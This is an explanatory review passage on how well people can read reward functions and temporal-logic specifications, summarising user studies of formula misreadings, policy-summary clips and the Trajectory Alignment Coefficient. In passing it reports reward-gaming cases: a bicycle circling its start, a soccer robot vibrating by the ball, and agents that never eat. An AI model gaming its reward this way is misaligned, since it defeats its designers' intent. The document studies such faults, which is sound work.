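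- Valid: every plan that meets the specification wins.
- Invalid: some plan that meets the specification loses.
- Invalid: no plan can meet the specification.

The correct answer depends on every plan the specification allows. For example, a specification might require the blue team to bring the flag home within 30 steps but have no rule about red players. Many of the plans it allows will win, but others run into a red player, so the specification is invalid.

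Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants did lean towards "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong when a losing plan was possible. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

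The specifications came in three formats: a raw formula, indented English text and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English text, but format had no clear effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. Length had no clear effect either, though all the specifications were fairly short.

Participants with more experience in formal methods were slightly more accurate (rank correlation 0.28). However, the 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

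In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. In their version of the game, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group just gave their answers. A second group first had to draw trajectories that met the specification, either three that won the game to answer "valid" or one that lost it to answer "invalid". A third group did the same, but software rejected any trajectory that broke the specification.

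| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw trajectories | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw trajectories, with software check | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, although a study with about 15 people in each group could also miss a modest benefit. The scores are higher than in the 2023 experiment, but participants chose between two answers instead of three.

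Without the software check, 34% of the trajectories people drew broke the specification they were trying to follow, which means many participants had misunderstood the rules or applied them carelessly. Others followed the rules and still reached the wrong conclusion. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that met it. They had apparently found three winning plans and missed the losing ones.

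One participant looked for losing plans by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This resembles checking a reward function by looking for bad behaviour with a high return. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help with this search. STL can measure by how wide a margin a trajectory satisfies a formula, so a program could show people the trajectories that barely satisfy it.

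### Misreadings by people who know the logic

Judging every permitted plan is demanding, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone misread the formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested more basic skills in *Little Tricky Logic*. Two of the researchers had heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

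They ran four rounds of surveys, using the first mainly to find good questions. The later rounds tested 57 students on a course that taught LTL, 29 researchers who had used it before, and 11 students from a later year who explained their reasoning aloud. The formulas were short and described simple things, such as a panel with three coloured lights. When translating formulas into English, the first group of students got 23% of their answers wrong, the researchers 15%, and the later students 24%. When translating English into formulas, the same groups got 47%, 28% and 47% wrong.

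The first set of figures may understate how often people misread formulas, because someone can translate "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" without revealing what they think "until" means.

The formula x U y ("x until y") requires y to happen eventually, but many people thought it could hold even if y never happened. For example, a robot that drives around on dirt forever breaks the formula (¬lava) U goal because it never reaches the goal, but a reader might think it satisfies the formula because it never touches lava. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud misread "until" this way in questions about lights or a toy locomotive.

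Other people assumed that x must stop when y begins, but x U y ("x until y") in LTL doesn't require this. The English word "until" is ambiguous on this point, as *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) shows with two sentences about robots. If a robot's motor is always on until it reaches its destination, most people would expect the motor to stop there. But if a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it needn't leave as soon as charging ends.

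A second common error involved "eventually". Asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, several people wrote

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This means that at some point the light is on, and from the next step it is never on again. Now consider the trajectory "on, off, on, off, off, …", in which the light stays off from then on. The light comes on twice, but the trajectory satisfies the formula, because the second "on" fits the description. The formula restricts what happens after that moment but not what happens before it. A correct version is

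(¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

which also keeps the light off until the moment in question. Four of the researchers' answers contained this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

People also added an "always" that wasn't there. The formula red → X X X red means only that if the light is on at the first step, it is on three steps later. Many people took it to apply whenever the light is on. This kind of error was also the most common in the online tutor described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). About 254 people had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025. They got 23% wrong, and 29% of the wrong answers involved a missing or imagined "always".

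*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, tested more groups and included a version of LTL for trajectories that end. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on three tasks.

| Group | Does this trajectory satisfy the formula? | Describe the formula in English | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a course that used the logic, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
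| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people recruited through a research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners who had only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the beginners' course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Checking a trajectory was the easiest task for every group, and writing a formula was the hardest. The groups can't be ranked against each other, because they answered different sets of questions and the people at the symposium were short of time.

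People may lean towards judging that a trajectory satisfies a formula, even when they have only a single trajectory to check. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers from the 2022 study and found that people had more trouble recognizing a trajectory that broke a formula than one that satisfied it.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

Language models can now translate plain English into temporal logic, but someone still has to check that the formula matches what the user meant. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes giving readers a short explanation of each formula and discusses timeline diagrams. Explanations may help, but the English versions in the capture-the-flag experiment did not clearly improve accuracy. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool for questioning agents that gives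 users a form with a fixed pattern to fill in, because its designers decided that general temporal logic would be too hard for lay users.

Another approach is to ask people about trajectories and use software to find the formula. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that starts with several candidate formulas. It computes trajectories that satisfy some candidates and break others, and the user accepts or rejects each one. In the red-light example, rejecting "on, off, on, off, off, …" counts as a vote against the faulty formula, and the user doesn't have to read the formula to cast it. The tool drops a candidate only after two such votes, so one mistaken answer doesn't eliminate the right formula.

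With this tool, novices did as well on LTL as people trained in the field. In the study Prasad and colleagues presented in a 2026 talk, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of eight judgements to choose among three candidate formulas and 13 to choose among nine. The method can't find the right formula if it isn't among the candidates, but users may then reject them all and learn that something is wrong.

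*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a similar method that builds a formula from the user's answers. In its example, the current candidate rule is that every pickup must lead to a later delivery. The software shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. This run satisfies the rule, but the user rejects it, so the software has to look for a different rule.

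These methods work because, if two formulas differ in meaning, some trajectory satisfies only one of them. A reward function scores trajectories rather than accepting or rejecting them, so the equivalent question is which of two trajectories is better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method for writing reward functions relies on that question.

### What changes when there are no weights

None of these experiments gave people a formula and a reward function for the same task, so we can't tell from the error rates which is easier to read. Checking a trajectory against a formula is also simpler than predicting what an agent will learn. Checking only requires going through the steps to see whether the conditions hold, while predicting requires comparing many possible trajectories and knowing something about the learning algorithm. Trained people make mistakes even when checking, which involves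 no rewards, so adding up rewards can't be the only difficulty.

The capture-the-flag task is closer to judging a reward function, because the reader has to imagine behaviour they haven't been shown. It is harder in one way, since a single bad plan makes the specification invalid even if an agent would be unlikely to choose it. But the reader doesn't have to work out which plan earns the most reward.

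In Hungry Thirsty, some experts' reward functions encouraged the agent to stay at the water and never eat. This behaviour breaks the formula F ¬hungry, which requires at least one step without hunger. Because the formula has no weights, a reader can see this without calculating anything or knowing where the food is. But it also means that every trajectory either passes or fails, so an agent that eats only once in 200 steps satisfies the formula. LTL can't express the goal of eating as often as possible.

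A designer could use STL to set a time limit:

G[0,180] F[0,20] ¬hungry

From each of the first 180 steps, the agent must now reach a step without hunger within 20 steps, so the layout matters again. In the 6 × 6 grid, food and water can be 16 steps apart, so an agent that gets thirsty at the food has to walk at least 32 steps, to the water and back, before it can eat again. No policy could reliably meet the time limit in that layout, and a reader can't tell this from the formula alone.

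## Does watching an agent's behaviour show people what it is rewarded for?

Most of the practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed trained an agent and watched what it did instead of predicting its behaviour from the reward function. Viewers of a rollout, a recorded run of a trained policy, do not have to add up rewards, and they can see behaviour that nobody would have thought to calculate. Inferring the reward function from the behaviour is much harder, and people often get it wrong.

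Watching behaviour also takes time, because a designer has to train a new agent after every change to the reward function. Selder and colleagues needed between 12 and 72 hours to train a single agent. The behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm, so a different algorithm might produce different behaviour from the same reward function. And recordings show only the situations that came up. For example, someone who watches an agent trained with participant P23's Hungry Thirsty rewards when the food is near the water will see it eat, but won't find out that the best policy never eats when the food is far away.

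Rare events are easy to miss for the same reason. If a car crashes on one drive in 100, ten recorded drives will contain no crash about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Recording hundreds of drives would help, but someone would have to watch them, and most of the footage would be uneventful. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to choose a small set of clips worth watching, called a policy summary.

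### Picking the moments that matter most

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments when the agent's choice of action makes the biggest difference. They define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will get after taking action a in state s. Reward bars break down this same estimate by type of reward. Suppose Pac-Man is in an empty corridor, and the estimates are 300 points for going left and 290 for going right, so the importance is 10. With a ghost on the left, the estimates might be 50 and 300, and the importance would be 250.

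In the experiments, the software built each summary while the agent played:

1. It calculated the importance of the states that the agent reached over 50 games.
2. It kept the five most important states so far. When a more important one turned up, that state replaced the least important of the five.
3. It saved 40 consecutive states around each choice, ten of them afterwards, so that viewers could see what led up to the decision and what came of it.
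4. After adding a clip, it passed over the next 50 states to keep the clips from overlapping.

All five clips may still show much the same thing, such as narrow escapes from ghosts. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. Less important situations can then stay in the summary if they are different enough from the others.

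Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched clips of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for picking the better player.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with the important clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In the second, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with the original method's clips as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the diverse version's. The clips from the start were especially misleading when people chose between the weakest and the strongest agent, which should have been easy. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and people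 expected it to lose.

These results concern how well an agent plays, not what it is rewarded for. The three agents learned the same game and differed only in training time, so a viewer who took the weakest agent's mistakes for preferences would have been wrong.

The selection rule also relies on the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir note that a weak agent may give low importance to states that people would consider important. A faulty reward function could have the same effect. If it contains no penalty for lava, the agent's estimates for crossing the lava and going round it may be nearly equal, so the summary may omit the crossing. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike in the most important states. The method is still a common baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared written summaries against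 it in a user study.

### Many reward functions fit the same clip

Even a well-chosen clip can't show what an agent is rewarded for if several reward functions would lead to the same behaviour. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car on an empty highway. The car stays in its lane at the speed limit whether its reward function puts more weight on efficiency or on distance from other cars, because there are no other cars to avoid.

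Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, show how much a viewer can work out from a clip. Their delivery robot pays a cost for every action and a further cost for crossing mud. In one clip, it takes two extra actions to go round a patch of mud. Compared with the direct route, this path has two more actions and one fewer mud crossing, so it can be optimal only if

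2 × (reward for an action) − (reward for crossing mud) ≥ 0

Both rewards are negative, so the penalty for mud must be at least twice the penalty for an action. It could be three times as large or three hundred. To set an upper limit, the viewer needs a clip in which the robot drives through mud. If going round a patch would take four extra actions and the robot goes straight through, the penalty for mud is at most four times the penalty for an action.

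| Cost of crossing mud, in actions | Going round takes 2 extra actions | Going round takes 3 | Going round takes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through | Through | Through |
| 2.5 | Round | Through | Through |
| 3.5 | Round | Round | Through |
| 5 | Round | Round | Round |

Someone who has seen clips of only the two-action and four-action cases can't tell a penalty of 2.5 from a penalty of 3.5, because both lead to the same behaviour in those clips. They lead to different behaviour when the detour takes three actions. Lee and colleagues call the set of reward functions under which a clip is optimal its behaviour equivalence class. More clips shrink this set only if they show situations where the remaining reward functions lead to different behaviour.

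Some reward functions differ but have the same optimal behaviour, so watching an agent that behaves optimally can't tell them apart. For example, a clip can't show whether a designer has doubled every reward or added potential-based shaping. All-zero rewards fit any clip, because they make every behaviour equally good. Lee and colleagues avoid the problems of scale and all-zero rewards by fixing the overall size of the weights in advance, but a person watching a robot has no such rule to go by.

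This reasoning also assumes that the agent behaves optimally. In Hungry Thirsty, a viewer who assumed this about the A2C agents that hardly ever ate would have misjudged what they were rewarded for.

### Choosing clips by what a viewer would infer

Huang and colleagues chose clips to narrow down the possible reward functions as far as possible. Their software models a viewer who starts with many candidate sets of weights and updates after each clip:

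P(θ | clips) ∝ P(θ) × P(clip 1 | θ) × P(clip 2 | θ) × …

Here θ (theta) is a set of weights, and P(clip | θ) is how probable the viewer would find the clip if the car had those weights. From 21,216 simulated traffic situations, the software picks the one in which the car's behaviour would most raise the probability of the true weights. It repeats the search to pick up to ten clips. A car that must merge ahead of or behind another car reveals much more about its weights than a car with the lane to itself.

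The choice of clips depends on the model of the viewer. A perfect reasoner could rule out every set of weights for which the behaviour in a clip isn't exactly optimal, and the software calculated that such a viewer would need only one clip. Real viewers can't do this, so Huang and colleagues tried five rougher models. In the most successful one, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if those weights would have led to a visibly different path.

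Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the clips, participants saw six test situations and, in each, picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style. The scores combined accuracy and confidence. People did better with the clips for the best rough model than with the single clip for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues picked that model as the best of five after seeing the scores, which makes a low p-value easier to get by chance. They also compared its clips with clips from random situations, which another 28 people watched, and found no clear advantage (p = 0.23).

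People tended to do well on manoeuvres they had seen. But if they had seen the car use only one of two opposite manoeuvres, they did worse on the other than if they had seen neither. For example, someone who had only seen the car merge ahead of others would tend to assume it always did so. When the researchers added clips to cover both manoeuvres in each type of situation, the selection did beat random clips, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, with no correction for the number of comparisons). Simply showing more clips made no difference.

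Viewers may sometimes simply expect an agent to repeat what it did in similar states, without reasoning about its rewards. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people extrapolate from clips in different ways in different contexts, and that summaries can work better when the method for selecting clips matches how the viewer reasons.

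Researchers can also check what viewers have understood and choose the next clip accordingly. In *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) argues that a clip is informative when it differs from what the viewer expects, so the best clip depends on the person. Lee and colleagues tested this approach with 204 people learning about agents in two grid games. One was the delivery task, with plain shapes and colours replacing the mud and other objects. Participants knew which features affected the reward and had to infer their weights.

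One group mainly watched clips chosen in advance. Another also took tests with feedback, and a third got further clips and tests on whatever they had misunderstood. All three then predicted the agent's path in new layouts. The researchers measured regret, the reward a predicted path would lose compared with the best one. Average regret was 0.42 in the first group, 0.29 in the second and 0.24 in the third. Only the difference between the first and third groups was clear (p = 0.027), and most of it came from the harder game. The median number of clips and tests was the same in all three groups, so the benefit didn't come from more material. The groups rated their own understanding similarly, so people in the first group don't seem to have noticed how much they had missed.

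### Showing the alternative

An ordinary clip leaves out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Amitai and colleagues added this to their driving videos by marking where the car would have gone after its second-best action. They couldn't use the HIGHLIGHTS rule to select the moments, because the car usually returned to its original path after a single different action and the two futures looked almost the same. Instead, they chose moments by how far apart the futures were after seven steps:

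importance = |V(state after the chosen action) − V(state after the alternative)|

V is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from its current state. The three agents had different reward functions, but all three included a penalty of 3 for a collision.

| | Changing lanes | High speed | Driving in the right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

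Participants studied four situations for each agent and then judged which of two rewards mattered more to it, such as high speed or changing lanes. In the first study, 115 people each used one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people used three. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| What people saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary clips alone | 31% | Not tested |
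| Clips with the alternative outcome | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative outcome and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was clearly better than every other condition in both studies. The difference between alternative outcomes and reward bars could have been due to chance, and Amitai and colleagues do not report testing either one against the summary clips. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the first study did not have this problem and its result was nearly the same.

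Scores of 31% and 45% are hard to judge because the baseline for guessing is unclear. The sample question has two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%, yet Amitai and colleagues describe both the alternative outcomes and the reward bars as better than random. Whatever the correct baseline, people who saw only ordinary clips answered wrongly more than two-thirds of the time.

The combination helped most with Agent 1. This agent received the most reward in the right-hand lane but had to change lanes to get there, so viewers could easily think it was rewarded mainly for changing lanes. The reward bars show the reward for being in the right-hand lane separately from the reward for changing lanes.

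In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, even though it worked best, and 28 ranked the clips with alternative outcomes first. In the first study, the summary clips had the highest average satisfaction rating and the lowest accuracy, though the differences in satisfaction were small enough to be due to chance.

### Watching a robot in order to correct it

Viewers don't always need a full account of the reward function. Someone who is teaching a robot may only need to find the one thing it has got wrong. In the user study of *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug. It had not properly learned one of four goals, such as staying away from a laptop. Each person taught it in three conditions:

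- The robot asked for a demonstration and gave no guidance.
- The robot first carried out the movement that its current reward function favoured.
- The robot named the feature it was unsure about, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain how to handle" followed by the feature.

The researchers then scored the behaviour learned from each person's demonstrations plus a fixed initial set against all four goals. On a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best movements available, the score rose by 0.021 after the sentence, but fell by 0.016 after the rollout and by 0.018 without guidance. The sentence was better than the other two conditions (p < 0.001), which did not differ significantly from each other.

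People who had watched the rollout often concentrated on the wrong feature, even though they had just heard a list of the four goals. A single movement can look poor in several ways, and watching it doesn't reveal which fault comes from a gap in the reward function. After a sentence named the right feature, nearly everyone reported concentrating on it. The researchers ensured that the sentence was always correct, whereas a real robot would sometimes name the wrong feature.

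Much of the improvement in score came from telling the learning algorithm what the demonstration was about, rather than from better demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the researchers knew what the person was trying to show, so they set the algorithm to rely on the demonstrations mainly for that feature. Without this adjustment, the score after the robot's sentence fell by 0.017, much like the others. When they applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the score after the sentence was still slightly higher, but the differences were no longer clear.

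The sentence was also ambiguous. Some people responded to "distance to the laptop" by keeping the mug as far away as possible, while others showed how close it could safely go.

Workload, measured with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, did not differ clearly between the conditions. It averaged 28.1 without guidance, 28.3 after the rollout and 25.6 after the sentence. Five people preferred the sentence, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. One person who liked the rollout found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from nothing.

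### Noticing that something is wrong

Viewers do better when they already know what the agent should do and only have to judge whether it is doing it. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked 34 people to watch a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of training. The participants knew the robots' goals and rewards beforehand. Their estimates of progress rose over time and followed the true learning curves, including the change in which robot was learning faster.

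In an earlier study, Hilpert and colleagues interviewed nine people as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice. One thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", though its reward function contained nothing about safety. The sample is tiny, but the mistake is easy to make, because an agent that has to avoid holes to reach its reward looks careful. A viewer who thinks the agent is cautious may then expect it to be careful where caution brings no reward.

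Watching an agent is especially useful when its reward function is hard to read. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) predicted that people would learn more from behaviour than from features and weights when a reward function was complex or its features made no sense to people. But people in their 2022 experiment coped with direct information even when there were many features, so the case for watching is strongest when people can't understand the features, as may happen with a neural network.

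Many of the best-known failures were obvious to anyone watching, even without knowing the reward function. A bicycle circled its starting point instead of heading for its goal, and a soccer robot vibrated next to the ball instead of playing soccer. One such clip is enough to show that something has gone wrong, but a fault can go unnoticed through any number of good clips if it appears only in a situation that nobody recorded.

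A designer who notices bad behaviour still has to find its cause. Knox and colleagues suggest using the reward function to compare the returns with and without that behaviour, which can show whether the function encourages it. If it doesn't, the agent may not have learned to do better, and rewriting the reward function could be the wrong fix.

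## Do alignment scores and plots help people choose between reward functions?

A designer can choose between two reward functions by training an agent on each and watching the results, but this takes time and the results depend on the learning algorithm. An alignment score is a quicker test. A person ranks some recorded trajectories from best to worst, and software measures how closely each reward function's ranking matches the person's. In a small study of practitioners making this kind of choice, the score helped a great deal, but the choices were unusually clear-cut. A reward function with a serious fault can also get a perfect score if none of the ranked trajectories shows the fault.

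### Counting the pairs that agree

Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) and used it to measure how far human-designed reward functions depart from what people want. The score compares trajectories two at a time. For each pair that the person has ranked, the software calculates which trajectory has the higher return under the reward function and its discount factor. Then

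TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way.
- Q is the number they rank in opposite ways.
- X₀ is the number tied only under the reward function.
- Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

This formula is Kendall's tau-b. Without ties, it reduces to (P − Q) / (P + Q), so a score of 1 means every pair agrees, 0 means half do, and −1 means none do. The person doesn't have to compare every possible pair. They can also rank gambles between trajectories, for which the software uses the average return.

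Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with the earlier driving example. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A risky drive ends in a crash one time in ten and has an average return of 4.

| Pair | A cautious person prefers | The reward function prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trip or risky drive | Safe trip | Safe trip |
| Safe trip or parked | Safe trip | Safe trip |
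| Safe trip or crash | Safe trip | Safe trip |
| Risky drive or parked | Parked | Risky drive |
| Risky drive or crash | Risky drive | Risky drive |
| Parked or crash | Parked | Parked |

Five of the six pairs agree and there are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

A tie lowers the score less than a reversal does. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise. Parking and crashing now tie, the risky drive still ranks above parking, and the other four pairs agree. The score is (4 − 1) / √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.55. If the function had ranked crashing above parking, the score would have been (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33.

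The score depends only on the order of the returns, so it can miss large differences in how much risk a function allows. If the return for a crash rises from −50 to −1, the four items stay in the same order and the score is still 0.67, but the crash risk at which driving stops being worthwhile rises from 17% to 91%. If the return for a crash is −91 instead, the function matches the cautious person's ranking on all six pairs and scores a perfect 1, but driving still has the higher expected return at any crash risk below 9.9%. The person would have to rank a drive with a smaller risk to find that out.

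The score also weights every reversed pair equally, whatever its consequences. A function that reversed only one pair, ranking parking above a safe trip, would also score 0.67. An agent trained on it would have a reason to stay parked, while the original function encourages reckless driving.

### Scores for equivalent reward functions

Two reward functions that rank all behaviour identically should get the same score, even if their numbers differ. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change when every reward is multiplied by a positive number or, in a task that never ends, when a constant is added to every reward. Potential-based shaping also leaves the score unchanged if the two sides of every comparison have the same distribution of starting states.

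The condition matters because shaping lowers each return by the potential of the starting state. Suppose a trajectory that starts next to the goal has a return of 5, and one that starts far away has a return of 4. If the designer gives the near start a potential of 3 and the far start 0, the returns become 2 and 4, and their order reverses. The simplest precaution is to record all the trajectories from one starting state, as Muslimani and colleagues did.

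Their proof assumes that trajectories go on forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return of a recording that stops after 200 steps still includes about 13% of the last state's potential (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Shaping could therefore still reverse the ranking of two trajectories with nearly equal returns.

### Why not measure the distance to a correct reward function?

Researchers already had ways to compare reward functions without training agents. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first adjusts both reward functions with averages that cancel any potential-based shaping. It then takes a sample of transitions between states and calculates the correlation ρ (rho) between the two sets of adjusted rewards. The distance is

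D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent functions have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1. If the sample covers the transitions that matter, a small distance also guarantees that an agent that is optimal for one function does nearly as well as possible on the other, even if the rules of the environment change. Muslimani and colleagues prove no such guarantee for their score.

But to check a draft by measuring distance, a designer needs a correct reward function to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. Wang, Ou and colleagues raise the same objection to two later distance measures, DARD and STARC, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. TAC instead needs a ranking, which a person can supply without writing any rewards.

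As a partial solution, Gleave and colleagues suggest producing several reward functions by different methods and trusting the largest group of similar ones. This works only if the methods don't share a fault. It would be risky with functions written by people, since many of the experts' functions for Hungry Thirsty failed in the same layouts.

Muslimani and colleagues also mention two checks that return only pass or fail. These are of little use for choosing between two imperfect reward functions, because both functions may fail. A check of only the best behaviour can also miss errors in how a function ranks other behaviours. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

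When the true reward function is available, TAC can also measure how far another reward function is from it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it this way to grade the reward functions their method produced. They recorded 500 trajectories from the same starting state while training an agent on the true reward and compared how the true and learned reward functions ranked them.

### Eleven practitioners, twelve choices each

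Muslimani and colleagues ran a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to test whether the score helps people. All had done research in the field, nine had taken a graduate course and three had used reinforcement learning at work. Sessions took about 90 minutes, mostly in person.

Participants first read the rules of the 4 × 4 Hungry Thirsty world, took a short quiz and played the game. The researchers told them they would be working with a domain expert and showed them the expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs, with a video clip of each. The researchers had actually produced this ranking from the task metric, the number of steps without hunger.

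In each round, participants saw two reward functions and chose the one that better reflected the expert's preferences. They completed four rounds under each of three conditions:

- They saw the two reward functions and nothing else.
- They also saw the TAC score of each function.
- They saw the scores and a plot comparing each function's ranking with the expert's.

The ranking and the clips were available throughout. To decide which function was better, the researchers trained agents on both with three similar algorithms, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. They ran each algorithm ten times with each of 18 combinations of settings. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen function spent more steps without hunger, both over all of training and at the end.

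| | Functions only | With score | With score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better function chosen | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 11.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

Both kinds of help improved accuracy (p = 0.01 with the score, p = 0.006 with the score and plot) and reduced workload on a modified NASA-TLX questionnaire (p = 0.003 and p = 0.02). The paper's abstract reports a 41% increase in success, which is relative to the starting figure of 65%. In percentage points, the gain was 28 to 30. Neither time saving was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.04 and p = 0.07), though both look large.

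Without the score, six participants (55%) did no better than chance, getting at most two of their four choices right. This is only weak evidence that those six were guessing, because four choices are too few to measure one person's ability well. Even if everyone had a 65% chance of making each choice correctly, about 44% of them would get two or fewer right.

Three participants made all four choices correctly from the functions alone, and faster than when they had the score and plot. Six others spent longer in the functions-only condition than in the other conditions and still did worse. One participant said the ranked runs contained all the information needed to decide, but that working through them on paper would be hard and slow. The score automates that work, since software can calculate the returns of 12 trajectories almost instantly.

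### What does the plot add?

The plot shows the expert's ranking in one column and the reward function's in another. A line connects each trajectory's place in the first column to its place in the second. If the rankings are identical, no lines cross. In the driving example, only the lines for the risky drive and the parked car would cross.

Each crossing is a reversed pair, so the plot and the score are closely related. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and if there are no ties, the score is

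1 − 2 × (number of crossings) / 66

A score of 0.67 therefore corresponds to 11 crossings, but it doesn't show where they are. The plot can show whether a function has put two runs of nearly equal quality in the wrong order or ranked one of the worst runs near the top.

Eight of the 11 participants (73%) preferred the condition with the plot, and one wrote that it "let me see exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". Seven liked the functions-only condition least. Two liked the score without the plot least because it was too aggregated to show what the number was based on.

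But the plot hardly changed what people chose. With 44 choices in each condition, the difference between 93% and 95% is about one choice. The score had already brought accuracy to 93%, which left little room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that the plot is useless. The plot may help more when a designer has to find and fix a fault than when choosing between two finished functions.

Participants never saw the plot without the score, so nobody knows whether they could have done as well from the plot alone. They had the videos in every condition, so the effect of the videos is also unknown. The 65% success rate therefore comes from people who had the reward functions, the videos and the expert's ranking but still often couldn't tell which function fitted the ranking better.

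### How hard were the choices?

Muslimani and colleagues took most of their reward functions from those experts had written for Booth and colleagues, and added some rescaled versions. They deliberately chose functions that differed in scale or range and that seemed to rank the four conditions by how good each looks in itself. These pairs are hard to judge by eye. They are also very unequal, as four of the 12 pairs show. The numbers in brackets are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

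| Better function | Steps without hunger after training | Worse function | Steps without hunger after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 10, 10] | 49.7 | [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0] | 1.6 |
| [−0.4, −0.5, 0, 1.0] | 44.3 | [−0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] | 1.2 |
| [−5.0, 0, −2.5, 5.0] | 29.7 | [−5.0, 1.5, 3.25, 5.0] | 1.2 |
| [−0.9, −0.7, −0.4, 1.1] | 39.1 | [−1.0, 0, 0.5, 1.0] | 30.8 |

In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function almost never ate. Only the last pair in the table was at all close. Either [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0] or [−5.0, 1.5, 3.25, 5.0] was the wrong answer in eight of the 12 pairs, so a participant who recognized the fault in one of these functions could use that knowledge again.

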